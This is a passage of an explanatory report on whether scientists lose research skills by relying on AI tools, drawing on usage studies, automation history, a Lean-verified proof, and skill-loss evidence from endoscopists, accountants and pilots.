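This is consistent with people supervising AI more closely where they know their own judgment matters, but harder requests may also just produce worse first answers. Follow-ups are also an imperfect measure of verification, because a request for a shorter paragraph counts as one, while checking a result against a laboratory notebook leaves no trace in the chat. OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the participants. The most common difficulty, named by 45.4%, was the time it takes to check and correct output.

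Liao and colleagues divided the scientists into three age groups: 18–29, 30–39, and 40 or older. The oldest group combines newly tenured professors with people close to retirement, so it is too broad to show whether researchers delegate differently late in their careers.

#### Anthropic's study of research sessions

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examines about 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models. They took place on consumer plans in August and September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports how often three activities appeared in the sessions, along with Anthropic's estimates of how much of their time researchers spend on each:

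| Activity | Share of researchers' time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Forming ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Data analysis's share of Claude Code use was about 1.7 times its share of researchers' time, while for forming ideas the ratio was only about 0.3. In a separate Anthropic survey of 528 scientists, mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences, forming ideas ranked first in importance to research results. Researchers therefore seem to use Claude relatively little for the activity they consider most important.

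Some scientists may hold back from using AI to develop ideas because they don't want to give up the part of the job they value most. Anthropic suggests that some prefer to do this work themselves, while others may think current AI isn't good enough at it. It also suggests that people may form ideas during sessions that the study labelled as something else. AI use in data gathering is limited because much of the work is physical. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a similar limit in Google's study.

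The tools' capabilities seem to explain much of the pattern. Tasks in the top fifth of Anthropic's ratings of AI capability appeared about twice as often on Claude as expected from the time researchers spend on them, and four times as often on Claude Code. Forming ideas made up 8% of a sample of sessions with Claude Science, a separate Anthropic product, which is slightly more than its share of researchers' time. If most scientists objected in principle to getting ideas from AI, the share should have been low there too. However, people who choose a specialised science product may have fewer objections than other researchers.

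Anthropic's 4.2% and the 68% in OpenAI's study are compatible because the first counts sessions and the second counts people. The scientists in OpenAI's study sent an average of about 320 messages each. A scientist who sent that many, with only three about ideas, would be part of the 68% even though ideas made up less than 1% of their messages. Forming ideas with AI can therefore be common among scientists and still be a small part of their use of it.

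#### Google's survey and the cost of verification

The scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed for Google spent a lot of time checking AI output, but estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research. Such estimates deserve some caution. Alex Glynn, of the University of Louisville, criticised similar ones in OpenAI's study, arguing that people are poor judges of their own productivity, and AI enthusiasts even more so.

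The scientists in Google's survey also reported a tendency toward safer research questions. This may be partly because projects with easily checked results become more attractive if AI speeds up analysis but checking stays slow. Selective delegation could then affect which questions researchers study as well as how they divide up the work. The survey doesn't establish this cause, and researchers also have other reasons to choose safe questions, such as funding.

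People who worry about accuracy don't necessarily check carefully. O'Brien and colleagues analysed 527 programming accounts, and in 52.8% of them scientists said they had judged the AI's code by running it. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. Running a program can reveal that it crashes, but the microbiology student's script could run without crashing after an agent had mislabelled two plates. Scientists who felt confident in their checking didn't reliably report different methods from those who felt less confident. Their confidence was more closely related to their trust in the tool and in themselves.

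Experienced programmers trusted their own ability more than the AI's, but they used it for much the same kinds of task as beginners did. Data handling, visualisation, debugging, scientific computing and statistical analysis made up 76% of the accounts that the team could classify by task. This casts some doubt on the idea that experts keep the difficult work for themselves, but the categories are broad. A beginner's statistical analysis might simply compare two averages, while an expert's might be part of a complex model. Each person also described only one occasion, so the accounts can't show which tasks people had decided to do themselves.

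The best tasks to do without AI depend on the researcher's concern. Researchers who doubt AI's accuracy can safely delegate work that is quick to check, such as reformatting a table, while those concerned about confidentiality can delegate anything that doesn't involve private data. For researchers who want to avoid skill atrophy, Mol recommends asking whether it is important to understand the answer. If it is, Mol tells the AI to respond with guiding questions instead of a solution.

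These rules can conflict. A doctoral student's first regression may use public data and take a supervisor five minutes to check, so it is a good task to delegate to AI as far as accuracy and confidentiality are concerned. But the student may need to do it themselves to learn how regression works. An early-career biologist told Ai2 that they limited their AI use for a similar reason while learning skills they hoped to teach future students.

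## What counts as losing a research skill

People use the word "deskilling" both for a student who never learns regression because an agent runs it and for a professor who slowly forgets it. They also use the word when an employer reorganises a job so that it needs less skill, and sometimes when a skill disappears and nobody misses it.

### Four meanings of deskilling

| Term | What happens | Example from data analysis |
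|---|---|---|
| Skill atrophy | A person's ability declines through lack of practice | A professor who wrote regressions for ten years can no longer write one |
| Non-acquisition | A person never develops an ability because a tool did the tasks that would have taught it | A student finishes a doctorate without having written one |
| Redesign of work | An employer reorganises a job so that it needs less skill | An institute has a central team choose every method, and its analysts only run approved scripts |
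| Harmless obsolescence | An ability stops being useful and people let it go | Nobody in the department can punch data onto cards |

Atrophy in a professor and non-acquisition in a student can leave them equally unable to write a regression today. But the professor probably still remembers what a sensible result looks like, and can relearn the rest faster than the student can learn it from scratch.

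In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Harry Braverman (1974) argued that employers redesign work to separate planning from execution. The mathematician Charles Babbage had explained the financial reason in 1832. An employer who has one worker make a whole pin must pay for someone skilled enough to do the hardest step, but an employer who divides the steps among several workers can pay for only the skill each step needs. In the early 1900s the American engineer Frederick Taylor told factories to move planning from the workshop to a separate department. Machinists might still remember everything they had learned, but their jobs no longer used that knowledge.

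Taylor replied to critics that everyone moved up, since labourers could now do machinists' work and machinists could become foremen. Braverman thought such promotions hid a long decline. Many of the new workers came from farms and had never known the older crafts, so they had nothing to compare their jobs with. Over several generations, people came to expect less of a "skilled" worker. Later critics objected that Braverman neglected the new skills workers gained. According to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025), Braverman himself thought it too simple to say that work steadily loses skill.

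Coding agents usually take over the execution and leave researchers the planning. Researchers who only plan may lose a source of ideas, even if their situation sounds better than the machinist's. Braverman's history quotes the researcher Elton Mayo's view that sciences grow out of practical skill, when a skilled worker tries to spell out what the skill takes for granted. A student whose supervisor writes the plan and whose agent carries it out does neither the planning nor the execution.

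In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind gives finding longitude as an example of a skill that became obsolete without harm. Finding a ship's longitude was once a major scientific problem, and now GPS gives longitude to people with no expertise. Nguyen says that nobody mourns this. But whether a loss is harmless depends on who has lost the skill and what they may still need it for. Drivers surely don't miss this one, but a ship's officer whose receiver fails in mid-ocean might.

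### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation can remove the practice that people need to supervise it. Her main examples came from the control rooms of industrial plants.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The rest is usually watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

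Taking over from the machine requires practice that the operator no longer gets. Someone who runs a plant by hand every day can move it smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice keeps overshooting in both directions. After a long period of only watching, the former expert may perform like a novice. Operators also find it harder to recall what they know about the plant, because recall depends on how often they use that knowledge. Even an operator in good practice needs time to get a feel for the plant's current state, and those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do so. Yet operators tend to have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal.

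Watching is also difficult because even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings helps little, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, the company installed the machine because it controls the plant better than the operator can. The operator therefore has no good standard for judging its decisions, which is why Bainbridge called the task impossible.

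The loss may take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand, and the new system depends on what they learned doing so. Their successors never had that practice, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace it. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most training, since their operators hardly ever have to step in. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

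Researchers usually have more time to take over than plant operators do. A microbiologist who distrusts a figure can spend a week rebuilding it. But a plant in trouble usually sets off an alarm, whereas a faulty analysis can produce a normal-looking figure, so the greater danger for researchers is that they never realise they should take over.

### When does a lost skill matter?

The plant operators Bainbridge described needed their skills to check the machine and to replace it when it failed. Researchers also choose many of their own questions, whereas a plant's owners decide what it should produce. This suggests that losing a skill matters if people need it for any of three tasks: checking the tool, working when the tool fails, or judging which questions are worth asking.

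"People" can mean only some researchers. A department may manage well with three members who can repair an analysis by hand, provided the others know when to ask them. Failure also includes losing access to a tool, and Mol points out that AI companies restrict some of their models and can raise prices at any time. Mol expects people to want to decide which questions are important even if computers produce all the answers.

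The test covers only a skill's usefulness, but people may value a skill for other reasons. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present.

### Mental arithmetic and calculators

Someone who multiplies 412 by 19 on a calculator should get 7,828. If they type an extra zero, they get 78,280. They can catch the mistake without being able to work out the exact answer in their head, as long as they see that it should be close to 400 times 20, or 8,000. Checking therefore requires rough estimation, which is easier than exact calculation.

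Losing the ability to do long division on paper is close to harmless for most researchers, because someone whose calculator breaks can usually use a phone. It is more harmful to lose a sense of how large an answer should be, because estimation also helps researchers judge questions. A researcher who can see that a study would need 40,000 patients to detect an effect won't spend a year planning it with 200.

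### Statistical analysis by a coding agent

Suppose the microbiologist's student grows three cultures of each of two strains and measures every culture ten times. A coding agent treats the 30 measurements for each strain as independent. If the ten measurements from one culture are almost identical, the real sample is closer to three than to 30. Since the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the agent's figure is too small by a factor of about

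$$\sqrt{30/3} \approx 3.2$$

A difference that seems to be 3.2 standard errors from zero, which looks like strong evidence, is really only about one, which could easily be chance. Because the code runs without an error message, the student has to know how the cultures were grown and why repeated measurements aren't independent to catch the mistake, but doesn't need to remember the graphing command.

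Lin and Sohail, in *Recalibrating Academic Expertise in the Age of Generative AI*, fear that researchers who delegate too much will develop "pseudo-competence", where they can generate a plausible research design with AI and feel sophisticated but can't recognise its basic flaws. They also consider programming skills especially vulnerable, including syntax, the logic of algorithms and debugging. These skills don't all matter equally for checking an AI agent's work. A student could test the agent by inventing data with a known effect and seeing whether its analysis recovers that effect, which takes a good grasp of statistics but very little knowledge of syntax.

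Being able to debug matters more when the agent fails at a task than when it is unavailable. Most researchers can wait out a day-long outage, but if the agent keeps misreading files from an unusual instrument, somebody has to find out why.

Analysing data by hand may also help researchers find new research questions, because they see odd values that don't show in a finished figure. An agent can flag outliers, but someone who knows the experiment has to decide whether a strange reading comes from a dirty lens or a real effect. For data analysis, the skills most worth keeping are therefore statistical reasoning and familiarity with the data. Losing fluency in a programming language matters less, as long as a colleague still has it.

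### A mathematical proof checked in Lean

In mathematics, software can now do almost all of the checking. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, is about 17 million lines long.

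The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had already checked the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs verified the steps, so nobody had to follow the argument.

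People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when *n* is greater than 2. If someone forgets to rule out zero, *a* = 0 and *b* = *c* is a solution for every *n*, and an AI could produce a formally certified proof that the theorem is false.

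Mathematicians can lose the ability to check a long proof line by line with little risk of accepting a false result, as long as they can read the result's statement and the checking software works. But knowing that a theorem is true is different from understanding why. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

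Understanding why a proof works matters for choosing the next question. Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on modularity, a deep link between two kinds of mathematical object, which now organises much of number theory. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines that a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof in 1990. Mathematicians would have known the theorem was true but would still have had to discover everything that made Wiles's proof important.

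Some evidence suggests that AI-written proofs are harder to learn from. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured how much of the available logical compression proofs used, for example by proving a fact once and reusing it. AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the possible compression, compared with 73% in Mathlib. Among proofs that used no automation, the figures were 55% and 86%. Other mathematicians often take reusable facts away from a proof, though a compact proof can still be obscure.

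AI may help people understand proofs as well as produce them, so a proof that is opaque at first may not stay that way. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the first proof's 17 million lines in about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, has also drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, though the November version still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

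Mathematicians disagree about how much understanding matters. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Nguyen replied that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers wrote that some mathematicians mainly want understanding and others mainly want to solve problems, and that neither attitude is wrong.

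However, Gowers agreed that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 every time. He found a similar pattern for other powers, and because he had discovered it himself, he understood the subject much better when he later studied it. A student who asks AI for a proof at the first difficulty may get a better proof but miss this kind of learning.

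An individual mathematician can safely use a theorem without knowing why it is true, but if nobody in the field knows, mathematicians may not see what further results it could lead to.

### Writing a paper

In The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, Tim Requarth describes a scientist trying to write the aims page of a grant proposal. The plan seemed clear in the scientist's head, but the logic keeps failing on the page. After an hour, the apparent wording problem turns out to be a gap in the reasoning.

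According to one theory, people often understand a subject implicitly, in a form they can't simply recall. Writing sentences turns vague intuitions into explicit claims, and the writer can then see which ones don't follow. Requarth cites decades of research showing that students who write about material learn more than those who only study it. If AI writes the text, the scientist may skip this thinking without noticing. This has happened in Requarth's own work, when an AI-written paragraph seemed good enough and he realised only later that he had never decided what he thought.

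The main objection is that the benefit may come from expressing ideas in any form, not from writing in particular. Presenting at a lab meeting or explaining a project to someone in another field can also expose a gap. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed much of their work on the psychology of decisions on long walks together. Even a conversation with AI might work, as long as the scientist does the explaining.

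Neither side has direct evidence about working scientists. A proper study would have to assign some established researchers to write their own grant proposals and others to have AI write theirs, then follow their careers for years. Requarth doubts that anyone will carry out such a study.

The objection is persuasive that working out the argument is what matters, but it depends on researchers replacing the writing with something as demanding. A colleague at a meeting may let a weak step pass, while in a written argument the gap stays on the page, where its author can find it. Researchers also can't easily tell when they need to struggle with the writing. As Requarth points out, a writer may be stuck on a paragraph because they are tired, can't find the words or don't know what to say, and all three feel much the same at the time.

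For writing, the test separates composing an argument from polishing prose. A researcher who works out an argument in Chinese and has AI translate it into English has still composed it. They must read English well enough to check the translation, and they may struggle without the tool, but they know why each claim follows from the last. Someone who asks AI to write a discussion section from a folder of results may be able to check every number in it and still miss the gap that would have suggested the next experiment.

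### Do research skills decline or change form?

In October 2026 the Chinese newspaper *Guangming Daily* asked six researchers whether AI would weaken people's ability to do research. Chen Xiaole, a pharmacy researcher at Fujian Medical University, said it would not. Chen looks for useful peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, in natural materials. Isolating one used to take weeks or months, and identifying it meant comparing fragments with a database one by one. AI can now suggest early which candidates are worth pursuing. Chen thinks the definition of research ability is changing with the tools, and that scientists gain time for work that needs more insight.

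Zhang Zhengde, of the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing, described a similar change at large research facilities. An AI agent that Zhang's team helped build matched human experts at fitting models to neutron data from five materials, and was about five times as efficient. At a related facility, researchers have moved from carrying out each step to setting the direction and the physical constraints. Zhang added that using AI forces them to state as explicit rules what they once knew only from experience.

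Others are more worried. Luo Tao, a civil engineer at Northwest A&F University, sees students ask AI for research topics and come back with rearrangements of existing work. In Luo's field, good questions often start with something odd at a construction site, such as an unexpected crack. Miao Dongjing, of China's National Institute of Metrology, thinks the first thing people lose when they habitually accept AI output is their sense of where an error might be. They may still know how to correct one if somebody points it out.

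Chen Xi, who maps the brains of young zebrafish, uses AI to ask more questions. Chen's team cuts each brain into 22,887 slices and must align the images. Before chatbots existed, a colleague's question led the team to align all the slices together instead of one after another, which greatly improved the result. More recently, Chen asked a chatbot what would follow if the remaining errors were systematic, and it listed possible causes such as distorted images and uneven staining. This fits the view that conversation can serve some of the purposes of writing, though with the chatbot, Chen supplied the crucial question.

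Despite their disagreements, nearly all of these researchers would give AI routine work and leave judgment to people. Ye Tao, an engineer at the China University of Mining and Technology in Beijing, expects some researchers to do this and others to hand over the judgment too, with only the second group losing the ability to work independently. Tao makes a similar proposal for mathematics in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, arguing that the profession should reward "proof digestion", such as explaining and refereeing proofs, more than being first to prove something.

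The harder question is whether people can learn good judgment without doing the routine work. Chen Xiaole is confident about choosing among AI's suggestions, but spent years identifying peptides by hand. Bainbridge made a similar point about the first supervisors of automated plants, who had learned their skills as manual operators. The success of experienced researchers is therefore weak evidence of how their students will do. Lin and Sohail regard directing and checking AI as a new kind of expertise that depends on already knowing the field.

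Braverman's history also suggests that if the definition of research ability changes with the tools, a real decline could look like progress to people who never knew the older standard. A fair comparison would keep the task the same. Researchers who trained with agents and researchers who trained without them could look for the same planted errors in an analysis, using any tools they liked. If both groups found the same number, that would support the view that the skill had changed form. If those who trained with agents found fewer, they would be worse at checking research, even if they had learned other skills.

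## Skill loss in experienced professionals

No published study appears to have measured established scientists' unaided skills before and after they took up AI. The closest evidence comes from medicine, accounting and aviation, where researchers could observe how experts worked without an automated tool they had grown used to.

### Polyp detection in four Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist moves a camera through the patient's large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. An AI detector marks suspicious spots on the video in real time.

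Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed such a detector in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience. After the installation, the detector switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did many procedures without it. The researchers compared those unaided procedures with the ones from the three months before the installation. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool.

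| | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, detector off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, detector on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, or 21% of its starting level. If the patients were comparable, about 6 in every 100 had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be slight or more than a third of the original rate.

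The missed growths were probably the less dangerous ones. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods.

### Other explanations for the fall

More of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, but the later patients were also younger. Their median age was 59 instead of 62, and doctors found adenomas more than twice as often in people aged 60 or over as in younger people. After adjustment for sex and age group, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before AI was introduced. However, the adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the centres had no recorded reason for 37% of the examinations.

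A heavier workload is harder to rule out as an explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of similar length, and the real increase was probably larger, because the second figure leaves out the first 100 procedures at each centre. A hurried doctor may withdraw the camera faster and see less, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors took.

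The date of the examination determined whether the doctors used AI, so they can't have saved the detector for the patients most likely to have adenomas. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about 20%, which would have taken the Polish doctors' original 28.4% to around 34%. But with the detector on, they reached only 25.3%. Either their own searching had become so much worse that AI couldn't make up for it, or something else, such as the workload, lowered detection both with and without AI. A comparison group of doctors who never received AI could have helped to settle this, but the study had none.

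The fall was also very uneven. It was largest at the two centres with the highest starting rates, as one would expect if those rates were partly luck. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. A few doctors may therefore account for much of the result, although these groups are small.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to find adenomas, because they did only 18% fewer unaided colonoscopies in the later period than in the earlier one. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was marking polyps. Doctors who have learned to wait for a box on the screen may search less carefully when the AI is off. This would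 be a change of habit, which could develop and reverse much faster than a loss of skill.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors with a reliable detector may put less effort into watching every frame and more into other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. That might be worthwhile while the detector is on. The Polish figures show no offsetting gain when it was off, though they include few measures of those other tasks.

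### Later results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. Three of the six had higher rates at the end than at the start, and the other three had lower rates.

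The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish one. Its confidence interval includes a fall to roughly 23% after the AI was removed. The measure excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a loss confined to those. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the detector, so they may never have relied on it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that any harm may disappear once people stop using the tool. They tested doctors who no longer had AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days.

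A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a centre that put AI detectors in half of its endoscopy rooms, so colonoscopies were done both with and without AI, as in Poland. Across 4,712 matched colonoscopies over three years, unaided detection didn't decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary learning over that time could hide a loss of skill.

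*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, raises a different concern. Doctors there found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI than with it, perhaps because the detector drew their attention to trivial growths. If so, the AI distracted doctors while they were using it, which is different from a loss of skill. The gap could also reflect differences between the patients, since the study didn't assign them at random.

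*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill. That study is a good reason to look for skill loss elsewhere, but the later results make it unsafe to assume that experienced doctors generally lose skill within three months.

### Accountants who lost their software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish company whose accountants had relied on a program to handle fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Accountants record the depreciation of these assets, meaning the value they lose over time. In Finland, a company's own accounts and its tax return can show different amounts of depreciation, and the differences build up over the years unless somebody keeps track of them. The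 program calculated both amounts and filled in the tax forms.

In 2015 the company switched to a general accounting system that couldn't do this, and the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. They struggled with calculations the old program had done for them. They also didn't know that it had been allocating the depreciation differences, so nobody allocated them after the switch. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a fuller account of the case, reports that the mistake came to light some months later, when the tax agency and clients asked why the balance sheets didn't match.

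The evidence comes from interviews, because nobody had tested the accountants' skills before or during their years with the program. The 2018 paper relies mainly on three people who had used both systems. One of them had never done the task by hand, so she had failed to acquire the skill rather than losing it. Finnish tax rules also change every year, so even an accountant who had forgotten nothing would have been out of date. The colleague responsible for keeping the others informed left soon after the switch, and the team lost much of its knowledge as a result.

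The case therefore provides little evidence of how quickly the accountants lost their knowledge. They could have lost most of it in the first year of using the program or in the last. The 2018 paper reports that the company used the program for more than a decade, but the later account gives the dates as 2008 to 2015.

### Airline pilots flying by hand

The difference between physical skills and the thinking that goes with them is clearest in pilots. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan their instruments reasonably well. They had more trouble with some of the mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display (Werfelman, *Use It or Lose It*, 2015).

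With all automation off, pilots have to remember where they are, where they are going and where they should be. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work". Pilots may retain the ability better if they keep thinking about the flight while the automation is flying the plane.

The experiment compared levels of automation and did not measure how each pilot's ability had changed over the years, so the pilots may always have found the mental work harder. However, research from the 1970s on pilots who had taken breaks from flying found a similar difference. Their well-learned hand control generally lasted, but their ability to remember procedures and make calculations got much worse within a few months. In a reply printed with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, the Polish team cites another aviation study as evidence that too much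 automation has also weakened pilots' manual skills.

### Which skills fade first?

Practised physical skills seem to last longer than the ability to keep track of a situation or remember what needs doing. This fits the Polish colonoscopies, where doctors still got the camera all the way through the large bowel in about 99% of unaided procedures after AI was introduced, but found fewer adenomas. The Finnish accountants could use a spreadsheet, but they didn't know about one of the calculations it had to contain.

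How quickly skills fade is much less certain. If AI caused the Polish decline, people can get worse at searching carefully within three months, even if they still practise regularly. Pilots' knowledge of procedures can fade within months if they stop flying altogether, but those who supervise an autopilot still get some practice. The accountants lost their skills at an unknown point over at least seven years.

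### How far this carries over to research

Endoscopists do much the same task hundreds of times and have a standard score for it. Researchers don't, which makes a similar loss much harder to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about this many procedures in each period:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.284 \times 0.716 + 0.224 \times 0.776)}{0.06^2} \approx 820$$

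A scientist who completes ten data analyses a year would need to work for 82 years before adopting AI and another 82 afterwards to provide enough data. A study could combine ten analyses from each of 82 scientists in both periods, though it would need more if some scientists were much better than others. The analyses would also need to be similar in difficulty and have known correct answers.

The variety of research work may protect some skills. A biologist who delegates every regression to an agent still has to think about statistics when refereeing a paper or questioning a student's results. But variety also means people use some skills rarely. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think automation can gradually weaken these peripheral skills without anyone noticing. A scientist who needs a particular statistical correction once every two years could easily forget that it exists if an agent always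 applies it.

Skill loss is more dangerous in research because feedback is slow. The accountants heard from the tax agency within months, but a flawed analysis can stand for years if nobody tries to repeat it. A professor who can still write a regression but no longer knows which samples the agent excluded, or why, might be like a pilot who has lost track of the aircraft's position. The parallel is plausible, but no one has measured whether it holds.

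The Polish study also suggests that trials of AI detectors may exaggerate how much AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors who regularly use AI may perform worse than they once did in the unaided procedures that serve as the comparison. For the same reason, an experiment that took a coding agent away from habitual users for a week could overestimate the time the agent saves.

### Worry is a poor measure of loss

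Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (June 2026) cites a survey of American health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. These figures show that the worry is common, but not that skills have declined. The article describes early results as "not good" and reports the Polish study, but it doesn't mention the Norwegian trial, which came out two weeks earlier.

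People who are losing a skill may not be worried. The Finnish accountants trusted their program completely, and one experienced accountant recalled that "there was no danger" because it worked. A scientist who does worry about forgetting how to program may deliberately practise and lose very little. A survey of researchers' fears could therefore overestimate or underestimate the actual loss.

### Remedies for experts

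The usual proposal is for professionals to work regularly without the tool, much as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with AI switched off, and separately auditing doctors' performance with and without AI. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

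The colonoscopy studies are an unplanned test of scheduled unaided work. In the later Polish period, the doctors did 47% of their procedures without AI, yet their unaided detection rate was lower than before. In Japan, where unaided work also continued, detection did not fall. Regular practice may therefore not be enough if people don't find out how well they are doing. A doctor is unlikely to notice a six-point fall from one day's patients, but an audit of several hundred procedures could reveal it.

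Working without AI also has a drawback. In the later period of the Polish study, doctors found an adenoma in about 3 more patients per 100 with the detector on than with it off. A scientist who repeats an analysis by hand loses only time and can compare the result with the agent's afterwards, but an endoscopist can't easily check what they missed.

The accountants' experience suggests that voluntary measures are weak. Their program could explain its calculations, but they rarely looked at the explanations. One colleague attended outside courses and trained the rest of the team, but some paid little attention because the software would handle any new rules. After they lost the program, the company made training compulsory. The accountants also worked backwards from old tax forms to reconstruct the program's logic, and wrote manuals. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two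 years after the loss. Since they were also doing the work by hand, nobody can say how much the training contributed.

The results suggest that pilots should practise the thinking as well as the flying. Researchers could do something similar while still using a coding agent. Before opening its results, they could write down which data it should have excluded and roughly how large an effect they expect, then look into any difference. This would take a few minutes and no programming, but nobody has shown that it preserves skill.

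Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each person works under both conditions in a random order. In research, such a trial could test whether regular practice by hand reduces skill loss. Scientists who use agents would spend six months doing one analysis a month by hand and another six months doing none by hand. At the end of each period, they would check an unfamiliar analysis for planted errors without using AI.

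## Learning research when AI does the trainee's work

A doctoral student who uses a coding agent from the first week may finish the degree without ever learning to analyse data, whereas an expert who relies on one may lose skills they already had. Doctoral students are among the heaviest users of agents, and agents are good at many of the tasks that research groups usually give to students.

### Work that was also training

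Trainees usually clean the data, debug the code and review the literature before a research group can publish, and they learn from doing so. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* describes the PhD as an apprenticeship in which students learn, as they work, to recognise a good question, pick a suitable method and tell which results need more work.

Suppose the microbiologist's student cleans the antibiotic measurements by hand. The student asks why readings from the edge of every plate look strange, and the microbiologist explains that liquid evaporates faster there. The student will check the edges from then on. A coding agent could have removed the odd readings in a minute and left an equally clean file, but the student would have had no reason to ask why they were odd.

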